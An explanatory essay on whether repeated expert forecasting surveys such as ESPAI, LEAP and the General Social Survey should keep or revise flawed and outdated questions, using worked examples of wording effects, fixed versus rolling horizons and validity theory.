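# Keeping or revising flawed and outdated questions in repeated expert forecasting surveys

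## Repeated forecasting questions and how they go wrong

A repeated forecasting survey asks experts the same questions about the future at intervals, so that readers can follow how expert opinion changes. A question can become outdated between rounds. Suppose a yearly survey asks AI researchers how many years will pass before an AI system can write a good high school history essay, and some of them think AI systems already can. They may answer zero, skip the question, or imagine a harder version of the task without saying so. If the organizers keep the wording, they can still compare this year's average with last year's, but the average now mixes forecasts with opinions about the present. If they rewrite the question to require a better essay, everyone is forecasting again, but the answers are no longer directly comparable with those from earlier years.

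History essays are among the 39 tasks in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the survey's organizers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, kept every task from their 2016 list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. They could instead have revised the doubtful items, closed them and written new ones, or asked old and new versions side by side.

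### Who answers, and how often

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from specialists, usually as numbers or probabilities, on matters that data cannot yet settle. When organizers repeat the exercise, each round is called a *wave*. In a *panel*, they return to the same people in every wave, while in a *repeated cross-section* they draw a new sample from the same kind of population. As Hillygus and Snell explain in *Longitudinal Surveys* (2015), only a panel can show who changed their mind. US election polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any moment, and panels show that these are not always the same people. A repeated cross-section is better at including newcomers to a population, which matters in a field that grows quickly. Panels also lose members over time. An American study of household incomes that began in 1968 had lost nearly half of its original members by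 1989. Answering one wave can also change a person's later answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning.

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The questions were nearly identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 people answered. The 2022 wave also included a small panel. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organizers wrote again to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 follow-up by another team.

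The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute mostly asks new questions. It first returned to an old one in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, according to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

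Economists have done this for much longer. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is the country's oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page. Croushore (1993) describes its respondents as private-sector economists who forecast regularly as part of their work. They take part repeatedly but miss some quarters, and the Philadelphia Fed warns that in the early surveys one identification number may refer to more than one person. The European Central Bank runs a quarterly survey of the same name for the euro area, also with a standing panel.

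In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of the group's replies after each round, and may then revise their own. The aim is usually to reach some degree of consensus. The same people return for each round, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists dropout, along with slowness, among the method's traditional limitations. Some organizers repeat a whole Delphi study years later.

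Unlike the other surveys discussed here, the General Social Survey interviews ordinary American adults about their attitudes and circumstances instead of collecting expert forecasts. It is useful here because of its long experience with fixed wording. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020), in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*, explain that each round uses a new representative sample and repeats a core set of questions word for word. The survey ran almost every year from 1972 to 1993 and has run every second year since 1994.

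All these organizers have to balance *continuity* and *validity*. Continuity means keeping a question and its procedure the same, so that readers can compare answers from different years. Validity is the degree to which answers support the conclusions people draw from them. It differs from reliability, which Hillygus and Snell define as the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the concept has not changed. Researchers could give the same answers about history essays for ten years, and those answers might still be worthless as evidence about the pace of AI.

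### What a change between two waves is made of

When the average answer moves between two waves, the movement is a sum of four parts:

observed change = change in belief + change in who answers + change in the measure + passage of time

Most readers want to know how much experts changed their minds, but results also shift whenever the mix of respondents changes. ESPAI's organizers went from recruiting at two publication venues to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held views similar to those from the original two, so the effect of this change was probably small, though it could have been larger. The survey's central question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In all three waves from 2016 to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree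 from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A change in the geographic mix would therefore move the result even if nobody had changed their mind.

A change in the measure is any change to the question or how organizers ask it, such as its wording, order, answer options or instructions. The resulting difference in answers is a *wording effect* when it comes from how the question is asked rather than from what respondents believe.

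If a question's deadline stays the same, a forecaster's answer should change as the deadline gets closer, even if their view doesn't. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year should put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A year later, if it hasn't arrived, they should say about 37%, because only nine years remain.

These parts can be impossible to pull apart. Imagine 100 experts who estimate, at the end of 2025, the probability that by the end of 2035 AI will translate *a* novel as well as a professional translator. Their average is 40%. Before the next wave an editor changes one word, so that the item now concerns *any* novel. The same 100 people answer a year later, and the average is 30%. Nobody joined or left, so the second part is zero. If the experts think in terms of a steady yearly chance, the calendar accounts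 for −3 points. That leaves

change in belief + change in the measure = −7 points

The experts may have become seven points more pessimistic while the new word made no difference. Their beliefs may not have changed, and the stricter word may have lowered their answers by seven points. Or they may have become five points more optimistic while the word lowered their answers by twelve. The two averages fit all three explanations equally well, and a larger sample would not help, because the difference between the averages combines two unknown effects. Separating the effects requires further information, for instance from asking both versions in the same wave.

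Surveying the same panel each time does remove one unknown, which is whether a change in the results comes from people changing their minds or from the luck of the sample. *Methodology of the RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll* (Kapteyn, Meijer and Weerman, 2014) gives this as a reason for returning to the same voters. The same reasoning applies to LEAP's first repeated question, which asks how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The question uses a scale of technologies on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the panelists who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the question were the same, these rises reflect changes in belief over nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute could also see that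 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% had lowered it by more than one level, which a comparison of averages would have hidden.

### Fixed dates and rolling horizons

The calendar's effect depends on the form of the question. A *fixed-date question* gives a calendar date, such as "by the end of 2030", so its horizon shortens with each wave. A *rolling-horizon question* gives a length of time, such as "within ten years", so its target date moves with each wave. The US SPF contains both. Its panelists forecast the next five quarters, a window that rolls forward, and also the current and following calendar years (Philadelphia Fed, *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation*, 2021). When panelists forecast the current year in February, their latest figures are for the previous year, but by November they have data for three of the four quarters.

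ESPAI asks for HLMI forecasts in years from the survey date rather than calendar years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of those who received the HLMI question said in how many years the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. ESPAI's name for the second form is the "fixed-years framing", which is confusing because the target year moves with every wave. The organizers then fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find where the average reaches 50%. They convert that point to the calendar year they publish, so the published year is not the answer of a median respondent.

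| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by one year while the distance shrank by seven. Both descriptions are correct, and they make very different headlines. In its first report on the 2022 wave AI Impacts chose the distance and called the timeline "about eight years shorter", on a figure of 36.6 years that it dated to 2059; the later journal article has 2060 and describes the expected date as having moved only one year. (Between 2022 and 2023 the choice hardly matters, since the date moved by 13 years and the distance by 14.)

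Which description better reflects the experts' beliefs depends on what they would have answered if they had not changed their minds. Someone who thinks of HLMI as a project with a completion date would have said 2061 in both surveys, and the distance would have fallen from 45 years to 39 just because time had passed. On that view, the experts' forecast barely changed. Someone who thinks of HLMI as a discovery that might come in any year, at constant odds, would have said "45 years" in both surveys, and the date would have slipped to 2067. The experts' actual forecast was seven years earlier than that. ESPAI's averages don't show which view its respondents held, and probably some held each.

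*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the recent shortening of timelines reflects real progress or an old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years away. Such a habit would make forecasts look stable when reported as "years from now", but the same forecasts would keep moving later when reported in calendar years.

### Five kinds of trouble

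A *drafting mistake* is a mismatch, present from the start, between a question's wording and what the organizers wanted to know. A debatable case comes from LEAP's first wave, which asked panelists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, describe AI progress up to then as slow, moderate or rapid. The white paper at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two differ. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% if it were not. That respondent should put the probability of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Titotal puts their best answer to the question as worded, the percentage of panelists choosing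 "rapid", at about 35%. The researchers had chosen the format deliberately so that they could score the answers in 2030, and they corrected the report's text. But they cannot tell which question each panelist had in mind, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

*Ambiguity* is a different fault, in which a question's wording allows more than one reasonable reading. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI use during school lessons from their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretations". When forecasters read a question in different ways, the average of their answers is not a forecast for any one reading. Murphy and colleagues also point out that these forecasters can each claim afterwards to have been the more accurate.

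Sometimes a question was sound when it was written, but *a premise has since become false*. LEAP's panelists forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and the form gave them a current level of 2%, taken from an economics working paper. A newer version of that paper has a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, which is nine times the figure on the form but little more than four times the newer one. If the organizers repeat the question, they must either show panelists a number they know is out of date or correct it and so change the measure.

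An *answer scale can stop covering the plausible range*. In a histogram forecast, an expert divides 100% among preset intervals, called bins. If the top bin for inflation is "4% or more" and inflation climbs to 8%, almost all experts will put almost everything in that bin, and their answers will no longer show whether they expect 5% or 12%. ESPAI has a milder version of this problem. Its respondents also forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the probability version of its timing questions, respondents usually give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the pooled forecast in 2023 put the 50% point for FAOL 93 years away. For respondents who gave less than 50% even at the longest distance offered, the date is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

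Finally, *the event may already have happened*, which makes the item a *resolved question*. This can occur while a wave is still open. LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a forecast on a benchmark from the research group METR. The benchmark rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. Panelists estimated the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the item had been whether the record would pass three hours in 2026, it would have resolved three days before the survey closed. Panelists who had seen the news would have answered 100% and the others something lower, so the average would have partly reflected how many panelists had seen the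 news.

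## The case for keeping the question unchanged

The simplest response to a flawed question is to ask it again exactly as before. Tom W. Smith, who directed the General Social Survey (GSS), made this the first law in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005): "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." If any part of the measure changes, including the order of the questions, organizers can no longer separate the effect of that change from a change in opinion.

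Defenders of the rule can accept that the old question is flawed, because a flawed question can still track change. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows correctly that its owner has lost three kilos since the spring. If the owner switches to an accurate scale halfway through, the records will show a loss of five. In the same way, repairing a question can distort a trend more than the fault did.

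### Bad reasons for changing a question

Researchers followed this rule before Smith named it. One of Smith's examples comes from a 1973 book on Detroit by the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, with Howard Schuman and Beverly Duncan. Residents had answered the same open-ended question in 1955 and 1971, and a first analysis showed major shifts in their replies. When the people who had sorted the 1971 replies into categories also sorted the 1955 replies, the shifts disappeared, because they had come from differences in the sorting.

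Many changes to survey questions are accidental. In one country of the International Social Survey Program, someone copied a list from A4 paper onto the shorter American sheet and cut off the last item of a scale. Other changes are deliberate. People who write questionnaires like to tinker, according to Smith, and organizations change their house style. Gallup first asked Americans about voting for a woman for president in 1936, and by the time the GSS adopted the item in 1972, pollsters had asked it ten times in five different wordings. Ten identical rounds would have given 45 pairs of years to compare. With five wordings, only between 5 and 15 of those pairs share the same text. Each new wording may well have been better than the one before, but it improved only the later rounds and made them no longer directly comparable with the earlier ones.

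Rewording a question can badly distort a trend because real opinion usually moves slowly. In an earlier article, *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994), Smith found that steady trends in the GSS averaged 1.1 percentage points a year. Small differences in wording can shift results by more than that. When pollsters asked whether homosexual relations between consenting adults should be legal, support was about 6 points higher if the question added "in their own homes" and 12 to 19.5 points higher if it added "in the privacy of their own homes". A pollster who switched from the plain version to the last one would have recorded a shift equal to more than a decade of change at the average rate.

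Smith also examined the 36 largest jumps in the GSS between 1972 and 1991, out of about 2,600 intervals of one or two years. Up to twelve came wholly or partly from changes in measurement, even though the GSS takes great care to avoid them. Of the ten that Smith attributed to measurement alone, nine came from context (the order of the questions or what appeared next to them) and one from the interviewers' instructions. None came from rewording the question itself. Following the First Law therefore requires keeping the question's context the same as well as its wording.

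### A leap in voter sophistication

The American National Election Studies show the harm that well-meant improvements to survey questions can do. From the 1950s to the 1970s, their researchers changed the wording and answer scales of many policy questions, often twice, to follow the latest thinking on which scales worked best. During those years, political scientists were using the answers to judge how well voters understood politics. *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and colleagues, had described a public whose opinions were a jumble of liberal, moderate and conservative positions. Later researchers, including Norman Nie, Sidney Verba and John Petrocik in *The Changing American Voter* (1976), found that opinions had become much more consistent between the 1960 and 1964 elections, and attributed this to the protests and ideological rhetoric of those years.

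In *The Unchanging American Voter* (1989), the political scientist Eric R. A. N. Smith rejected this "great leap forward". The question wording had changed between the same two elections, so the measures of consistency could not show whether voters had changed. He concluded that, without usable evidence of a surge, one must assume there was none.

That last step goes further than the evidence, because the new wordings are compatible with either a real surge or none. His better evidence comes from other measures, including political knowledge, which showed no growth from 1956 to 1976. But he also says that knowledge and consistency are different aspects of sophistication, so the lack of growth in knowledge doesn't settle whether consistency grew. Researchers later ran experiments to separate real change from artifacts of the new scales. Such an experiment measures the wording effect only at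 the time it runs. Anyone who applies the result to 1964 has to assume that the effect was the same then, because nobody can go back and ask the new questions in 1960.

### The missing "should"

The General Social Survey (GSS) lost part of a series through an accidental wording change. In 1988 it began asking people whether they agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". In 2020 Jeremy Freese, one of the survey's principal investigators, discovered that the word "should" was missing from every wave from 2006 to 2018, although the documentation still showed the original wording. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld had used the series to argue that no other American attitude had changed so fast. He recalculated the rate of change in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (2023).

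| Wording | Period | Rise in approval, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions, treated as one | 1988–2018 | 1.88 |
| Original only | 1988–2022 | 1.67 |
| Without "should" only | 2006–2018 | 2.68 |

Rosenfeld concludes that mixing the versions slightly exaggerated the change. His main finding still clearly holds, since attitudes in the GSS changed by an average of only 0.34 points a year.

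The difference between 1.88 and 1.67 points a year is weaker evidence about the missing word than it looks, because the two rates cover different periods. A rise of 56 points comes to about 1.87 points a year over 30 years and 1.65 over 34 years, so if approval had stayed flat after 2018, the rate would have fallen by about this much even if "should" made no difference. The drop from 67.6% approval in 2018, without "should", to 64.4% in 2021, with the word restored, is more direct evidence. But the GSS had also moved from interviews in people's homes to online and telephone answers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Rosenfeld warns that this switch could have caused the drop.

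One word was accidentally left out of the question, and the effect is unknown. There are no data for the original question between 2004 and 2021, the period in which same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States.

### ESPAI and the 40-year mistake

AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, keeps the questions nearly identical from one survey to the next. It counts this among the survey's strengths because it can then report changes over time accurately. The exceptions are new questions and small edits to descriptions that have become inaccurate over time. In 2023, 32 of the 39 task descriptions were identical to those of the year before, and the other seven were new.

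A question left unchanged across ESPAI's four waves lets readers compare six pairs of years. If the organizers had reworded it for the third wave, in 2023, only two pairs would share the same wording. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 from the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2016 wave and compared the two sets of results. Their survey could have filled the long gap between ESPAI's first two waves, but AI Impacts notes that the team reworded or altered many questions, which makes the results harder to compare.

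The organizers have rarely used their exception for inaccurate wording. One item, for example, concerns recognizing an object in varied settings after seeing a single labeled image of it. In 2023, respondents still read that "currently" deep networks often need hundreds of examples, with a reference from 2015. This statement may lead some people to picture an older state of the art, but deleting it might also change the answers, and the organizers would not know by how much.

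Grace and colleagues have even kept a mistake they acknowledge. In the probability version of the timing questions, the last date is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for the other items. They explain in a footnote that the discrepancy entered an earlier survey by mistake and that they left it in place for consistency.

The mistake does no obvious harm to comparisons of HLMI forecasts from different waves, because everyone who received this version saw the same three dates, but it does harm comparisons between HLMI and FAOL within a wave. Suppose a respondent gives 40% for 20 years ahead and 60% for the last date on the form, whatever it is, because they treat it as "the distant future". On a straight line between the two answers, the probability reaches 50% after 30 years if the last date is 40 years away, as for HLMI, and after 35 years if it is 50 years away, as for FAOL. ESPAI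 fits a curve, but the shift would go in the same direction. HLMI would seem to arrive earlier than FAOL partly because the forms differ. This could explain only a small part of the roughly 70-year gap between the two forecasts, since half the respondents never see these dates, but it makes the gap harder to interpret.

Changing 40 to 50 would have made HLMI and FAOL easier to compare within a wave, but HLMI answers harder to compare across waves. Most readers of ESPAI want to know whether researchers expect HLMI sooner than they used to, so keeping 40 was the better choice for them.

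AI Impacts has kept the wording identical but has been less strict about the rest of the procedure. It lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Changes of this kind caused most of the measurement jumps in the General Social Survey. Between the same two AI Impacts surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. An order effect probably doesn't explain most of that shift, given how much AI had advanced in the meantime, but identical wording does not rule it out.

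### When a constant error cancels

The bathroom scale gives the right trend because its error is always two kilos. Write *b* for what respondents believe and *e* for the error that the question adds. The change between two waves is then

(b₂ + e₂) − (b₁ + e₁) = (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The second bracket is zero only if the error has the same effect both times. Identical wording makes that more likely but cannot guarantee it. If a flaw cuts every answer in half, for example, a rise in belief from 20% to 40% will appear as a rise from 10% to 20%. The wording has not changed, and the survey still reports only half of the movement. (Readers who looked at the ratio would get the right answer, since both pairs double.)

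ESPAI's 40-year mistake may have had this kind of uneven effect. The combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, beyond the last date on the form, and 24 years in 2023, well inside the range. If the choice of last date matters most to people whose 50% point is near or beyond it, the mistake shortened the 2016 forecast more than the 2023 one. ESPAI's series would then understate how much timelines have shortened. Nobody can check this from the existing answers, because no one who gave probabilities for HLMI saw a 50-year date.

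The altered GSS question is a clearer example. Its wording did not change from 2006 to 2018, but the statement that same-sex couples "have the right to marry" was false in almost every state in 2006 and true everywhere after the Supreme Court's decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. People who took it as a statement about the law could move from "disagree" to "agree" without changing their attitude. Rosenfeld similarly argues, about the rate of 2.68 points a year, that the altered wording is closer to a question about what the policy is, and that policy was changing even faster than opinion. Since nobody asked the original question in those years, part of the steep rise may also have been a real acceleration in support.

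Tom Smith expects his First Law, which is to keep the wording constant, to be enough in the vast majority of cases. He accepts that constant wording can fail, and his Second Law covers what to do then. Six of ten basic background questions in the GSS went unchanged from 1972 to 2004, but those six cover matters such as sex, age and household size, which are about as stable as survey topics get. Smith also notes in a footnote that two examples of outdated questions involve technology, and he considers this no coincidence because technology often changes fast. Forecasts about AI are therefore a much harder case for the First Law than the questions on which Smith built it.

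Keeping the question unchanged also helps only with measuring trends. Holding an error constant does not help someone who wants to know how likely HLMI is by 2050 and does not care whether the estimate has risen or fallen.

### A limit on the organizers

A fixed text also gives organizers less room to steer the results. An organizer who knows which phrasings produce early dates could move the headline figure by choosing among them, and a commitment to last year's wording removes that option. AI Impacts addresses the suspicion that ESPAI's organizers might adjust the survey "in subtle ways" to please its funders. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to do this. Readers have to take Grace's word for that, but they can check whether the questions have changed. ESPAI's organizers noticed in early waves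 that answers depended on framing, and they have kept all the framings since, which stops them from quietly dropping the ones with inconvenient results.

Organizers who keep the wording fixed still decide which answers to put first. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reposts Grace's announcement of that year's survey, which begins with a forecast of 37 years until HLMI. Grace openly described the figure as "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions, which had produced much later dates in 2016, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would have missed this. For the 2023 wave, the organizers registered their planned analysis in advance, which rules out some of the choices that fixed wording leaves open.

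A commitment to keep the original wording makes it harder to manipulate the question later, but it also preserves any slant the first drafters gave it. If a flawed question happens to produce answers that suit the organizers, they can cite continuity as a respectable reason to keep it.

### Correcting the report and leaving the question alone

Organizers can fix some flaws after the survey is over by changing how they describe the answers. In LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, panelists predicted how the panel would vote. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these predictions as probabilities, then changed the description.

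In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* explained why it was wrong to read the panelists' answers as probabilities. Each answer is a predicted share of votes, and it does not show how confident the forecaster is. If one panelist is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure, both will answer 30%. Similarly, a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

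One of the white paper's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, pointing out that the panel's later verdict was meant to settle the question. By December 2, the institute had changed the white paper and its public announcement, but not the question or the answers. Instead of reporting a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, it now reported that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to say that it did.

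titotal would have preferred a new set of questions. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, and separate questions that researchers could score would cover what the panel will say. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the panel's future verdict is worth forecasting for its own sake. A stubborn panelist may be certain to call progress "rapid" whatever happens, and can still make a useful prediction of what everyone else will say. titotal found this reasonable but doubted that a single question could separate the two. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognize it. Another person may give the same answer because they think the panel will choose at random.

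Keeping the scenarios stable is practical because a rewrite would disrupt more comparisons as more forecasts come to depend on them. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to build on its scenario-based approach. In the eighth wave, it asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. In the tenth, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, it asked for forecasts of life expectancy and economic growth under different levels of AI progress by 2030.

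The correction worked because the institute had misdescribed the question and could still report it accurately. It could not fix the answers of panelists who had misread the question, and it did not address Bouchard's earlier objection to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that setting the minimum this high could push people's forecasts upward. The author from the institute replied that panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Rewriting the white paper cannot show how the panel would have answered if the lowest scenario had involved almost no progress.

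## The case for revising the question

Tom Smith's First Law is to leave the measure alone, but his Second Law gives an exception: "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change." Organizers can keep every word of a question and still fail to measure the trend, because the world the words refer to has changed and the question's error has changed with it.

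### How an unchanged question goes wrong

Inflation affects any question that mentions a sum of money. The Townsend plan, a 1930s proposal, would have paid $200 a month to each couple over 65, which was highly generous at the time. That amount would now sound miserly, so lower support today would not show that Americans had become meaner towards the old. For the same reason, the GSS raised its top income bracket from $25,000 and over in 1972 to $110,000 and over in 2004.

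Another of Smith's examples is a rolling-horizon forecast. From 1946 to 1950, pollsters asked Americans whether they expected the United States "to fight in another war within the next ten years". People thought of something like the Second World War. After the Korean War broke out, it was no longer clear what kind of war counted, so the pollsters changed the phrase to "world war" to keep the question about the same event.

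Smith uses two survey questions to illustrate how fast technology changes. In 1937 Gallup asked people whether they would rather get national news from a daily newspaper or from a radio, then the main news media. By the 1950s television had joined them, and people who preferred it had no way to say so. A question from the 1940s about racially integrated streetcars became obsolete when the streetcars disappeared.

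A question can also contain a claim that stops being true. The GSS originally asked about spending to "halt the rising crime rate". Writing in 2005, Smith pointed out that crime had not risen in most of the previous 15 years. Respondents who knew this and still wanted more spending had to accept a false premise in order to say so. (The GSS began testing other wordings on parts of its sample in 1984.)

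Sometimes a question is sound, but opinion has moved out of the range it can measure. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a question no longer distinguishes people whose attitudes differ, and it can hardly measure further change in the same direction. A forecasting question has the same problem when every expert answers 98% or more.

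The General Social Survey's question about marital status is a milder case. Its wording never changed, but as more couples lived together without marrying, the answers no longer fully described people's living arrangements. The organizers kept the question and added a direct question about cohabitation.

Smith considers lopsided answers and changed facts clear reasons to revise a question. Changes in language are harder to judge because organizers are often unsure when a word has changed enough to matter.

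### The argument and its premises

The argument for revising is that a series of answers is worth having only if each point in it measures what the question was meant to measure. If a question has a known flaw, some points do not. An unbroken series of flawed answers therefore has little value, and organizers should not repeat the flawed question in the next wave just to continue the series.

The first premise is too strong, because a constant error, like the bathroom scale's, does not spoil a trend. For this reason, Smith's Second Law is narrower than the argument and does not justify repairing a question that has been equally bad from the start. For instance, the law applies to ESPAI's 40-year date only if the date's effect on the answers has changed between waves. The first premise does hold, however, for readers who care about the level of a forecast and not its trend.

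The second premise holds better for some flaws than for others. The false claim about rising crime may have put off many respondents, or most of them may have ignored it and answered a question about crime in general. A survey that has only used the flawed version has no data on which happened, so its organizers are guessing about the flaw's effect whether they keep the wording or change it.

### Valid for one conclusion and not for another

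In the now dominant view, validity depends on the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on them. The psychologist Samuel Messick took this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) and applied it to questionnaires as well as tests. Michael Kane, another influential theorist, also ties validity to interpretations and uses. The professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests", as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021). Some theorists object, and textbooks often treat validity as a property of the test itself, calling a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

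On this view, a question can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. For example, readers conclude from ESPAI's timing questions that between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. The evidence for this is good, because the HLMI date and the FAOL date both moved earlier, the latter from 2164 to 2116. Readers also conclude that human-level AI will probably arrive around 2047. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates undermines this second conclusion, because the two questions concern nearly the same event.

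Grace and colleagues warn that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". AI Impacts also uses the answers to refute the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. A survey can do this even if its respondents are poor forecasters.

The timing questions are an imprecise gauge even of mood. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely changed while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, so only the second series suggests that researchers had come to expect much slower progress. Together, the two series are better evidence of large swings, such as the one in 2023, than of small ones.

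Organizers therefore have to decide what they want to conclude from a question before judging whether it needs revision. Messick's two main threats to validity also help them choose what kind of revision to make. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure leaves out part of what it should cover, as Gallup's news question did after television arrived. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something irrelevant influences the answers, such as whether a respondent knows that crime is falling. Organizers can sometimes fix the first problem by adding a question and leaving the old one unchanged, as the GSS did with cohabitation, but they usually have to remove words from the existing question to fix the second.

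Pretesting a question before the first wave does not permanently establish its validity. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can strengthen or contradict over time.

### A new definition in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, is the clearest example of revision among surveys of AI researchers. They changed many of the questions from the 2016 ESPAI.

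| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey, new respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines must do for HLMI | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Standard of comparison | Human workers | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Cost | Machines must also be cheaper | No condition |
| Disruption to science | Respondents assume none | Not mentioned |
| Years ahead, HLMI | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 50 |
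| Narrower milestones | "Feasible" for a leading lab within a year | "Achieved and made public" |
| Years ahead, milestones | 10, 20, 50 | 1, 5, 10 |

The team also changed some task descriptions. ESPAI's high school history essay became a ten-page essay for a college class, although the paper's discussion still calls it a high school essay.

Zhang and colleagues explained that the new wording of the milestones makes it easier to determine objectively whether one has happened. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab could do something it has not tried. One of the milestones was for AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. When the paper appeared in 2022, no AI system had done so, and the team could not say whether the task was still too hard or no large lab had tried. The milestone was clearly unmet under the new wording, but scoring the forecasts under the old wording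 would have required settling that question first.

The new definition of HLMI comes without an argument for it, but it has advantages. Under the old definition, a single obscure task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to postpone HLMI. The new one allows such exceptions and uses O\*NET, a widely used dataset of the tasks in current occupations, to define which tasks are relevant. It also compares machines with the workers of 2019, so the standard does not rise if people get better at their jobs.

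The revised milestones still allow a comparison with 2016, though only in one direction. Write F for the year in which a milestone becomes feasible and A for the year in which somebody achieves it in public. Nobody can achieve what isn't feasible, so F cannot be later than A. If the 2019 forecast of A is earlier than the 2016 forecast of F, then

F(2019) ≤ A(2019) < F(2016)

and the expected date of feasibility has moved earlier, even though nobody asked about it in 2019. If the 2019 forecast is later, the difference may only reflect the wait between feasibility and achievement. For 13 of the 18 shared milestones the 2019 forecast was earlier. Researchers had put an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller in 2059 and now put it in 2034.

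Zhang and colleagues are too confident when they write that in such cases they can be certain that beliefs changed. Each milestone had fewer than 40 forecasts on average, and only three of the individual differences were statistically significant on one test and none on another. The team had also changed the dates on the form, moving the furthest date in the probability version from 50 years ahead to ten. As with ESPAI's 40-year date, a nearer last date could bring forecasts forward without any change in belief, and the inequality doesn't rule this out.

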